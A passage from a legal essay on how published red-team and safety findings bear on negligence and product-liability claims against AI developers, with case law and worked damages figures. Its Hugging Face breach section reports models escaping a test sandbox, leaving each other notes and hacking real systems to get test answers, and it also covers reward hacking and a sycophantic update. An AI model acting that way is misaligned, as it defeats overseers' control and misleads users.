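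Many cases will be closer calls. If the chatbot persuades a woman with diabetes that giving up insulin is an act of self-respect, the illness differs from the one in the paper, but the fault is very similar and the danger is just as plain. A court should probably treat her injury as a result of the same risk. If a man asks how much insulin to take and gets the wrong number, the paper supports his claim much less. Both cases involve unsafe medical advice, but retraining the chatbot not to discourage medication would probably not have corrected the dose it gave him.

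The rule makes it harder for plaintiffs to change their description of the risk halfway through a case. A narrow finding is good evidence of carelessness, but it tends to limit the carelessness to the specific risk it describes. A system card's broad statement about unsafe medical advice avoids that limit but is much weaker evidence. The plaintiff's best reply is that a reasonable developer that saw one failure would have looked for related ones. That argument works for the woman with diabetes, because any doctor could have told the developer that other patients also depend on their medication.

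The California court acknowledged in *Cabral* that it is debatable whether a judge or a jury should decide if an injury was within the range of risks. The Restatement favours juries, because the answer depends on the facts. But California judges have sometimes decided the point themselves and ended the case. In *Bryant v. Glastetter* (1995), police had arrested a drunk driver on a freeway, and another vehicle killed the tow-truck driver who came to remove her car. The appeal court held that she owed him no duty to prevent that death, because her drunkenness had only put him in a place where someone else could hit him.

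### From test results to injuries

A test can identify the kind of harm that later occurs and still poorly predict how often it occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses. A developer therefore cannot rely on a good score to show that an injury was unforeseeable.

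Some harms are also harder to measure than others. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found in a preliminary analysis that different benchmarks measured concrete harms such as fraud fairly consistently, but that their scores were not directly comparable for privacy, political campaigning, or hate, harassment and violence. If a plaintiff cites a poor score for violence and the developer cites a good one from another benchmark, both scores may be accurate, because the two benchmarks may have measured different things under the same label.

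The rarer a fault is, the less a clean result should count against a demonstrated failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, when the harm rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. A model that fails once in a hundred attempts would get through 520 independent prompts without a failure only about 0.5% of the time (0.99^520), whereas one that fails once in ten thousand would do so about 95% of the time. The second model's clean result would therefore do almost nothing to rebut a fault that someone had found and reproduced.

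The number of steps between the tested output and the injury matters too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teamers stop as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely compare the result with what people could do using ordinary tools such as web search. This problem is small in the epilepsy case, because the man only had to follow the advice. It is much larger when someone would need skill, equipment and weeks of work to turn a model's answer into an injury.

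Language models had been outperforming experts on some written biology tests, which raised concerns that they could help novices make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that modelled the process of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

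The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with access to them (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6%). The researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers, so these cannot explain the result. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers for the most specialised task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

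A developer could use this trial to argue that a high score on a biology test did not make a real attack foreseeable. The developer could also dispute factual cause, since some participants succeeded without a model. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

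The trial does not show what later models can do. Newer models may avoid the errors that held participants back in 2025, such as wrong genetic sequences, and users may become better at prompting. A developer that releases a much more capable model in late 2026 could not rely on this result without a new trial. Even a small increase in the chance of an epidemic could justify expensive precautions. Whether the developer would also be liable for an attacker's deliberate misuse is a separate question.

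### The Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit security flaws. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. An internal research model carried out most of the breach, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

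In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks appeared to be impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and they had improvised a message board to leave each other notes. Nobody seems to have predicted the incident in this much detail. The models also relied on a flaw that the software's maker did not know about.

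The breach looks much easier to foresee when it is described more generally. OpenAI acknowledged that "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to get credit for a task, is a long-standing problem and occurs in every current frontier language model. It had also published a small example in the September 2024 system card for its o1 model. During a hacking test, the program that o1 was supposed to attack failed to start, which made the task impossible as set. The model found a misconfigured control system on the testing computer and used it to obtain the answer. The incident stayed within OpenAI's test machines and harmed nobody, which is an important difference, but a model had already responded to an impossible task by exploiting the equipment around it.

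Published evaluations had covered the hacking skills separately. OpenAI cited work by the UK AI Security Institute as showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly carry out long, complex cyber operations, and wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". To use those results, a plaintiff would have to show that they were public before the breach. The results would also prove only that the models could carry out such an attack. The o1 example is better evidence that a model might try one without being asked, so a plaintiff would have a stronger argument using both findings.

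A California judge would probably have little difficulty finding this category of harm foreseeable. The plaintiff's best evidence for the later stages would come from OpenAI's own records. In May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI found a serious compromise of the package software on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The models got out again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's concession that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

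OpenAI could argue that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. That may help against a claim that requires senior staff to have actually known, but it is less persuasive in ordinary negligence, where what the on-call staff knew would generally count as the company's knowledge. The warnings also came from the same environment and involved the same kind of behaviour, so OpenAI would struggle to call them too general.

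The July incident is a weaker match for an injury caused by a released product. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If a customer's agent broke into someone's computer, OpenAI could argue that the incident revealed a danger of its research environment, and the plaintiff would need evidence about the released version.

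Other developers would also struggle to call a similar breach unforeseeable now. Axios reported that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### When the AI acts on its own

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being told to. A developer in this position might argue that the AI's independent behaviour broke the causal chain, as a stranger's unforeseeable crime can. California has restricted this argument through Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers a pharmacy chain that deploys a chatbot as well as the company that trained it.

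Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, connected it with cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). But the law does not make developers liable for everything their systems do. The plaintiff must still prove the claim, and the defendant can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill that September to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence.

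In a suit over the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could not escape liability by saying that the models had acted alone. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated that combination of events. Judges may have trouble separating the two arguments, because a developer can describe the same behaviour as autonomous or as unforeseeable. But a plaintiff can at least rebut the claim that the behaviour was unforeseeable, and an earlier published finding is an obvious way to do so.

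The law may change few outcomes at first. Baker Botts says some developers have tried the defence the law forbids, but the developers in the cases Ramakrishnan examined relied on their precautions instead. The law also does not specify whether it covers harm before 2026. Adam Raine died in April 2025, so if OpenAI tried to blame ChatGPT's autonomy for his death, the court would first have to decide whether the new rule applied.

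## When leaving a known risk in place is negligent

Jurors have to decide which precautions a reasonable company would have taken, because knowing about a danger does not by itself make a developer negligent.

### The Carroll Towing formula

The best-known way of deciding when leaving a known risk in place is negligent comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944, the barge broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had worked on the mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull, and it sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could probably have kept the barge afloat.

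In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the probability that a barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was negligent if B was less than P × L. Hand did not assign numbers to these quantities. He reasoned that because the harbour was full of wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges, it was fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during daylight working hours.

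Jurors rarely hear the Hand formula, because judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the Third Restatement of Torts lists the same three considerations: the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the burden of preventing it. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so it is useful to compare a precaution's burden with only the part of the harm it would prevent. That burden includes effects on people other than the defendant, such as users whose chatbot becomes less useful because of a safeguard.

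A published finding mostly changes P, the probability of harm. It can also change L, the severity of the harm, if it shows that the failure is more dangerous than anyone had thought, or B, the burden of preventing the harm, if the researchers tested a fix.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations a year with the epilepsy chatbot about giving up medication they need. Before the lab publishes its paper, the developer's own tests suggest that the chatbot encourages users to stop taking it in 0.7% of these conversations, or 700 a year. Most of those users ignore the advice or come to no harm, but one in a thousand suffers a serious injury, at an average cost of $1 million, so the expected loss is $700,000 a year.

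The developer could add a filter that recognises these conversations and tells the user to speak to a doctor. The filter would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 80% of the failures. It would also wrongly refuse 1% of the 10 million ordinary questions people ask the chatbot about their medicines each year. If each lost answer was worth $10 to the person asking, users would lose $1 million a year, so the full burden would be $1.5 million a year.

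Then the lab publishes its paper, with a failure rate of 7%, ten times the developer's estimate.

| | Failure rate | Expected loss per year | Loss the filter would prevent | Burden of the filter | Careless to go without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paper | 0.7% | $700,000 | $560,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| After the paper | 7% | $7 million | $5.6 million | $1.5 million | Yes |

On these figures, leaving the risk in place becomes negligent at a failure rate of about 1.9%. That threshold includes the cost of wrongly refused questions. If the plaintiff's expert leaves them out, the filter costs only $500,000 and the developer looks careless even at 0.7%. The two sides would probably argue about the $10 assigned to each wrongly refused question as much as about the lab's methods, and the developer would have a reason to exaggerate that figure.

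The developer could also dispute the 7% failure rate. With 14 failures in 200 conversations, the true rate for scripts like the lab's is probably between about 4% and 11%, well above 1.9%. It would do better to argue that the scripts were unrepresentative of real use, since a low enough failure rate among real users would justify leaving the filter out.

But the developer could have measured that rate by reviewing a sample of real conversations. If the review cost $50,000, that was trivial compared with a possible $5.6 million a year in preventable injuries. The plaintiff's easiest argument about breach may therefore be that the developer never checked. To prove causation, though, he would have to show that checking would have led to a fix and that the fix would have prevented his injury.

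### The risk-utility test

In a design-defect claim, jurors make a similar comparison about the product. In California, they weigh how grave and how likely the danger was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design, as Groban (2026) summarises the test for the state's supreme court in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. The figures in the example would all be relevant to that comparison.

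The result could be different in California, though, because *Barker* can shift the burden of proof to the developer. Uncertainty about whether the real failure rate was above 1.9%, which hurts the plaintiff in a negligence case, would then hurt the developer. Jurors in a strict design-defect case may also use hindsight, so a man injured in February could rely on the 7% figure even though nobody had measured it by then.

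Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design. For a chatbot, this could be the filter, a retrained model, or an earlier version without the fault. The alternative has to be safer overall, and a retrained model that never discourages medication but gets more doses wrong may not be.

### When no reliable fix exists

Some faults have no reliable fix. For example, developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, yet the UK AI Security Institute's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. A developer is not negligent for failing to make a fix that does not exist, but it may still be negligent in deciding who gets the model, how closely to monitor for problems, or when to release it.

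Suppose no filter works on the epilepsy chatbot. Refusing every question about medicines would prevent $7 million in injuries but cost users $100 million in lost answers, so a reasonable developer would not do it. If staff could review suspicious conversations and contact users quickly enough to prevent half the injuries, at a cost of $2 million a year, this monitoring would prevent $3.5 million in injuries at the higher failure rate but only $350,000 at the lower one. The lab's finding would therefore make monitoring worthwhile, even though it did not show how to fix the chatbot. The developer might also limit the release, for instance by sending medication questions to a pharmacist when a user has mentioned epilepsy.

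Delay is harder to value. Delaying a new product by three months deprives people of it for that time, and is worthwhile only if the developer is likely to learn or fix something in the meantime. Delaying an update usually deprives users of much less, because they keep the version they already have.

When California judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty, they also consider whether it had a practical way to prevent the harm. Groban gives the example of a church that had visitors park across a busy street. The church could ask for a crosswalk, but only the authorities could install one, and the court did not find the church morally to blame. A company that hosts its own chatbot can change it without anyone's permission. It gives up most of that power if it lets people download the model, so the decision to allow downloads deserves more care.

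### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in April 2025, before releasing a GPT-4o update that it withdrew days later. According to its 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company had changed the model's training in several ways, including rewarding answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in check.

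Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI decided that the favourable results outweighed the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

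A plaintiff would have trouble proving the probability of harm from the testers' comments, which were mostly about tone and style. Testers probably feel uneasy about many harmless updates, and a company that stopped for every such comment would release very little. But the burden of waiting was small. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI could have spent a week or two finding out what was bothering its testers. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small chance that the update would make the chatbot encourage people's worst ideas would probably have justified the delay.

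OpenAI then promised to block launches over this kind of unease, even when the numbers look good. In a negligence case over an injury during those few days in April, the rule on subsequent remedial measures would probably bar the plaintiff from using that promise to prove negligence. If OpenAI released another model over similar objections, the plaintiff could point out that the company had broken its own rule.

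### Industry custom, standards and safety frameworks

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios and so missed weather reports that might have sent them to shelter. Although few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Hand held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Industry custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but a developer cannot win merely by showing that its rivals ignored similar papers.

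Official standards work in much the same way. Choi expects that useful guidelines would help plaintiffs prove carelessness, and that a developer's compliance would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. Existing guidelines are not very useful for this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks. The man with epilepsy could cite it to show that developers should test and monitor their systems, but jurors could not use it to decide whether a 7% failure rate was acceptable.

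Choi suggests that experts compile lists of the worst AI development practices, as some organisations have begun to do for cybersecurity. Agreeing on the worst practices seems more achievable than agreeing on the best ones. Such a list would naturally include leaving a reproducible report that a model gives life-threatening advice unread for eight months.

Many developers also publish safety frameworks that commit them to certain tests and precautions. American courts generally let jurors consider a company's internal rules without treating them as the legal standard. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which involved a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that the department's rules for such driving were admissible as evidence of what due care required. If a company's own rules automatically set the standard, the company would have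 a reason to write undemanding ones.

The most useful part of a framework for a plaintiff is probably a commitment the developer broke. If the epilepsy developer had promised to investigate every credible safety report within 30 days, it would struggle to argue that investigating this one was too burdensome. A developer that kept all its commitments has some evidence of care, but the evidence is weak if the framework covers only dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Showing that the framework allowed a release would also not help much if the developer had set the threshold itself and never explained its choice.

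### Grimshaw v. Ford

In May 1972, a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at about 30 miles per hour. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died of her injuries. Her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

Ford had crash-tested the design before selling the car, and the fuel tank had failed in impacts at 21 miles per hour. Ford's managers knew the test results and sold the car anyway. Evidence at trial also showed that Ford could have strengthened the rear and made other changes, for $15.30 a car, that would have kept the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Other improvements would have cost between about $2 and $8 each.

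The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). The court found evidence that Ford had put off the repairs after "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

That criticism is awkward for anyone who accepts the *Carroll Towing* formula, which requires a company to balance injuries against costs. The best explanation is that Ford got the balance badly wrong by counting its own savings and giving too little weight to the people in the car, when a few dollars would have prevented many of the injuries. Still, jurors may dislike the calculation itself. Kip Viscusi found in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) that mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily for doing a cost-benefit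 analysis, and that companies that put a higher value on life could face larger awards. A developer that wrote down the worked example above would have good evidence that it had thought about the problem, but its lawyers would worry about how jurors would react to the figure of $1 million per injury.

Ford's crash tests resemble a good red-team finding because they used the actual design and identified the part that failed. The plaintiffs' lawyers had to get the results from Ford. When a red-team finding is published, the plaintiff already has the equivalent of those results and needs the company's files mainly to learn what a fix would have cost and who decided against it.

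### The first Los Angeles social media trial

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. The trial was a test case connected with about 2,000 other lawsuits, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). K.G.M. blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters for her depression and other problems.

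K.G.M.'s lawyers relied heavily on Meta's own documents. One memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Another document recommended recruiting "tweens" to do well with teenagers. The lawyers also used Project MYST, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. According to testimony reported by ProPakistani (2026), the survey found that parental and household factors had little association with how attentive teenagers were to their social media use. K.G.M.'s lawyer presented the survey as evidence that Meta knew of potential harms and kept them from the public. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he remembered little about the project beyond its name, though a document seemed to show he had approved it, The American Bazaar reported.

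The memo about 11-year-olds shows that Meta knew children below its minimum age were using Instagram heavily, but not that the app was hurting them. Project MYST did not measure injuries to K.G.M. or anyone else. It is mainly relevant to whether Meta took adequate precautions, because a company that has learned parental supervision makes little difference cannot easily defend itself by pointing to parental controls.

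The companies argued that researchers had not established that social media causes mental illness, and that K.G.M.'s medical records described abuse at home. Meta also defended some of its choices as reasonable trade-offs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the jury that its policy on beauty filters was a "balance" that let people express themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). This amounts to a risk-utility argument, and the jurors evidently did not find it sufficient.

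The jury that found against Meta and YouTube deliberated for nine days and was not unanimous, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. In that trial, witnesses described internal warnings that encrypting chats by default would make child predators harder to investigate. Encryption also protects users' privacy, so a jury in a negligence case would have had to weigh that benefit against the danger.

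On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial and rejected their argument that Section 230 protected them (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She also held that the First Amendment did not shield them (MLex, *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Both companies have appealed (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026), so the verdict is not yet a reliable guide for the ChatGPT cases.

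Damaging evidence also does not help everyone who claims a loss. In a separate case, a California appeal court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims that four school districts brought against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

### When knowledge supports punitive damages

Punitive damages require more than ordinary carelessness. The *Verdict Form* in K.G.M.'s case required jurors to decide whether she had proved "by clear and convincing evidence" that each company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. That is a higher standard of proof than the more-likely-than-not test for negligence.

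In California, malice includes despicable conduct that shows a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Judge Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta had run Instagram this way, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center.

A plaintiff suing a company must also connect the misconduct to an officer, a director or a managing agent, so it matters who in the company learns of a finding. If a junior safety researcher at the epilepsy developer read the lab's paper and forgot about it, the company might be negligent, but punitive damages would be unlikely. They would also be unlikely if the company had retrained the chatbot and cut the failures from 14 to 2. If instead the chief executive saw a confirmed 7% failure rate and turned down the filter because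 refusals made people use the chatbot less, the case would look much more like Ford. If the Raines can prove their allegation that Sam Altman personally overruled requests for more testing, it would help them meet this requirement.

The US Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Grimshaw's original punitive award was about 50 times his compensation, whereas K.G.M.'s punitive award equaled the compensation. Lily Gray's family received no punitive damages because California does not allow them in wrongful death claims. A dead person's estate can sometimes recover them in a separate claim, so the form of the lawsuit may affect how much a developer pays for ignoring a finding.

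### A safer product that the company had not released

Gilead Sciences sold tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF), an HIV drug that has helped keep many people alive but can damage the kidneys and bones. It had also invented a related drug, TAF, which seemed to work at a much lower dose. In a two-week trial, Gilead gave TAF to 20 people and TDF to 10. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and got approval to sell it in 2015, two years before the TDF patent expired.

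About 24,000 patients sued, alleging that Gilead had known TAF was safer and had held it back to make more money from both drugs. Gilead denied this, saying the early results had not shown TAF to be better. The patients conceded that TDF was not defective. A Court of Appeal let their negligence claim proceed in January 2024, but the California Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to one on 3 August 2026.

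California's highest court held that Gilead owed the patients no duty of care when it decided whether and when to bring TAF to market. Groban reasoned that a company cannot reliably know a drug is safer before large clinical trials, and that most drugs fail before they reach the market. Juries would be judging old research decisions in hindsight. The duty might also discourage companies from studying alternatives, since promising early results could be used against them. This concern, which the court accepted, is close to the argument that liability discourages red-teaming.

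The patient group PrEP4All objected in *California Supreme Court Decision* (2026) that the ruling left thousands of people without accountability for choices that had put profit before safety. The majority doubted that makers of nondefective products could be liable for injuries but expressly left the question open. California Courts Newsroom's *Gilead wins key ruling in suit over AIDS medication side effects* (2026) overstates the ruling by saying the court declared that they cannot be liable. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that represented industry groups on Gilead's side, notes in *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* (2026) that plaintiffs can still claim negligent design and use a safer alternative as evidence of it.

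Someone injured by a chatbot should therefore argue that the chatbot was defective, rather than that the developer was slow to release a better one. Suppose the epilepsy developer had a new model in testing that passed all 200 of the lab's scripts. The new model would help the man show that a safer design was feasible if he argued that the old one was dangerously designed. If he conceded that the old model was acceptable, he would have much the same problem as Gilead's patients.

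Developers can use some of the court's reasoning. A model that does well on 200 scripts may fail in ways nobody has tested, just as a drug may have side effects that a two-week trial of 20 people does not reveal. But a developer can usually change a chatbot without years of trials and a regulator's approval, and it can try the new version on a small share of users first, so it can learn fairly quickly whether a fix works. OpenAI would also have trouble relying on *Gilead* because much of the opinion is about the duties of product manufacturers, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service.

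Groban also made a point that helps plaintiffs. He wrote that moral blame, one of the *Rowland* factors, exists where a company actually knows of a hidden danger and fails to take reasonable steps to avert harm. A developer that confirmed the lab's result and told nobody would fit that description well. But Apple was found to owe no duty in *Modisette* despite its own patent application, so knowledge alone would not decide whether a duty exists.

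### Malfunctions that speak for themselves

All these plaintiffs needed evidence of what the company should have done differently. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule would let some people injured by AI reach a jury without that evidence.

Ramakrishnan's proposal adapts an existing rule of product liability. If a new car's steering locks on a straight road and the driver has done nothing unusual, jurors may infer that the car was defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part. The adapted rule would apply when a model's behaviour was "closely analogous to an intentional tort or crime", or when it clearly violated people's legitimate expectations of safe performance.

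In the epilepsy case, the developer could still show the jury its tests, its attempts to fix the fault and the number of useful answers that a filter would have blocked. Jurors would weigh the same burdens and benefits as in the worked example, but the developer would have a strong reason to produce the figures, which seems sensible because the developer has the logs.

A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when care makes a bigger difference to the failure rate. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and their chatbots encourage a suicidal user once in 100,000 relevant conversations, while careless developers' chatbots do so once in 1,000. If each group has the same number of such conversations, about 99% of the failures will come from careless developers. If care only reduces failures from 10 in 1,000 to 7, the figure is 59%. Published comparisons of different developers'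 models could help courts estimate how much difference care makes. If it makes little difference, a rule of inferring carelessness from a malfunction is harder to defend as a judgment about what the developer did, although a court might still adopt it because the developer can explain the failure more easily than the victim can.

The rule would help less with ordinary mistakes, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis, because the patient would still need evidence that the developer should have done better. Ramakrishnan also proposes that developers owe a duty to people who suffer only emotional or economic harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. That duty could help the survivors in the San Francisco cases, whose injuries are mainly psychological, though they would still have to prove that the chatbot caused them.

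## Harm done by users and third parties after the danger was documented

The man with epilepsy followed bad advice and had an accident. In many of the cases now in court, a ChatGPT user deliberately attacked or threatened someone, or died by suicide. OpenAI can argue in these cases that the user, not the company, caused the harm. By early September 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over such harms, mostly against OpenAI, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

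### When another person's act ends responsibility

A superseding cause is an act by someone else that ends the first wrongdoer's responsibility. A deliberate crime often qualifies. But the Second Restatement of Torts makes an exception when the likelihood of that act is part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a security firm hired to keep burglars out of a warehouse cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar if it left the warehouse unlocked.

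The California Supreme Court applied this exception in *Landeros v. Flood* (1976). A doctor had treated a baby girl for a twisting leg fracture, failed to recognise signs of abuse and sent her home, where she suffered further beatings. Paediatricians had described "battered child syndrome" in a well-known 1962 paper. The court let the girl try to prove, with expert witnesses, that a reasonable doctor would have made the diagnosis and expected more abuse. If she could, the beatings would not end the doctor's responsibility, because further abuse was the danger that made the diagnosis important.

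A red-team finding could be used in much the same way as that paper. Suppose researchers show that a chatbot helps users who say they want to hurt a former partner, and the developer carelessly fails to fix the fault. If a user then attacks a former partner with the chatbot's help, the developer will have trouble arguing that the attack was a superseding cause.

The exception helps only if the developer owed a duty. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about athletes whose coach had sexually abused them, the California Supreme Court held that a defendant generally has no duty to protect people from a third party. The main exceptions to that rule are for defendants that helped create the danger or had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim.

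Much therefore depends on what the plaintiffs say OpenAI did wrong. If ChatGPT encouraged a user to be violent, OpenAI arguably helped create the danger. If OpenAI merely learned that a user was dangerous and told nobody, the victims will probably need to show a special relationship.

*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is a helpful California precedent for claims about encouragement. A Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because reckless driving by listeners was the foreseeable risk of the contest. It also rejected a free-speech defence.

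Defendants can cite *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which an appeal court dismissed a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne over the suicide of a nineteen-year-old who had been listening to his records. The court distinguished *Weirum* because the radio station in that case had urged its listeners to act in real time. A chatbot that replies to one person's stated plans seems closer to the radio station than to a recorded song.

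Liability is also harder to establish when the harm is suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court wrote that a careless defendant could be liable for a suicide if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to suicide, but not if the person could still control the act. The families suing OpenAI, including the Raines, may do better to argue that suicide was the very hazard the safeguards should have reduced.

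OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) against the claim that it should have found these users professional help. The California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. But the court was partly concerned that such a duty would discourage voluntary, noncommercial help, and ChatGPT is a commercial product.

### General knowledge and knowledge of one user

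A car rental company knows that some of its customers will drive drunk. This is a reason to have sensible rules for everyone, but not to refuse a particular customer. If a man smells of whisky when he asks for the keys, however, handing them over may be negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone the owner knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it.

Red-team findings almost always give a developer general knowledge of a danger, which helps show that it should have built better safeguards for everyone. A safety flag or a victim's email gives the developer knowledge of one user, which helps show that it should have closed that user's account or called the police. A paper showing that chatbots will discuss attacks is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI should have reported a particular person.

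The pending cases differ a great deal in what OpenAI allegedly knew about the user:

| Case | Harm | Alleged knowledge of the user before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe* | Stalking, then death threats | A weapons flag, a ban that OpenAI reversed, and a report from the victim |
| Tumbler Ridge | Eight people killed | Conversations about gun violence that led to a ban and a staff debate about calling the police |
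| Florida State University | Two people killed | No flag or report, but conversations that OpenAI should have caught |
| Soelberg | A murder and a suicide | Delusions that were visible in his conversations |

No court appears to have ruled by early December 2026 on whether OpenAI owed a duty in any of them.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a San Francisco woman alleges that ChatGPT deepened the delusions of her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. He allegedly used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her and sent such material to her family, friends and colleagues. One report gave her a "Final Integrity Score" of 26%.

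On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated a user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and told him the deactivation had been a mistake. On 13 November, Doe wrote to OpenAI, identified him as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" in its reply, but she heard nothing more. Within weeks he was threatening her, and police arrested him in January 2026.

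Doe's first claim is negligent entrustment, which suits these facts well. OpenAI restored an account, so she can argue that it did more than fail to rescue her.

The weapons flag is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It concerned a different danger from stalking, and OpenAI may have had a good reason to think the flag was wrong. Doe did not have the user's chat logs when she sued. She knows of one of the most alarming details in her complaint, a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September. The screenshot does not establish what an OpenAI reviewer could have seen in August.

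Her November email is much better evidence, because it named both people and described the danger. She would still have to prove that a ban would have helped. He made most of the threats by voicemail and text message, which he could do without ChatGPT, and he had been circulating the reports for months before she wrote.

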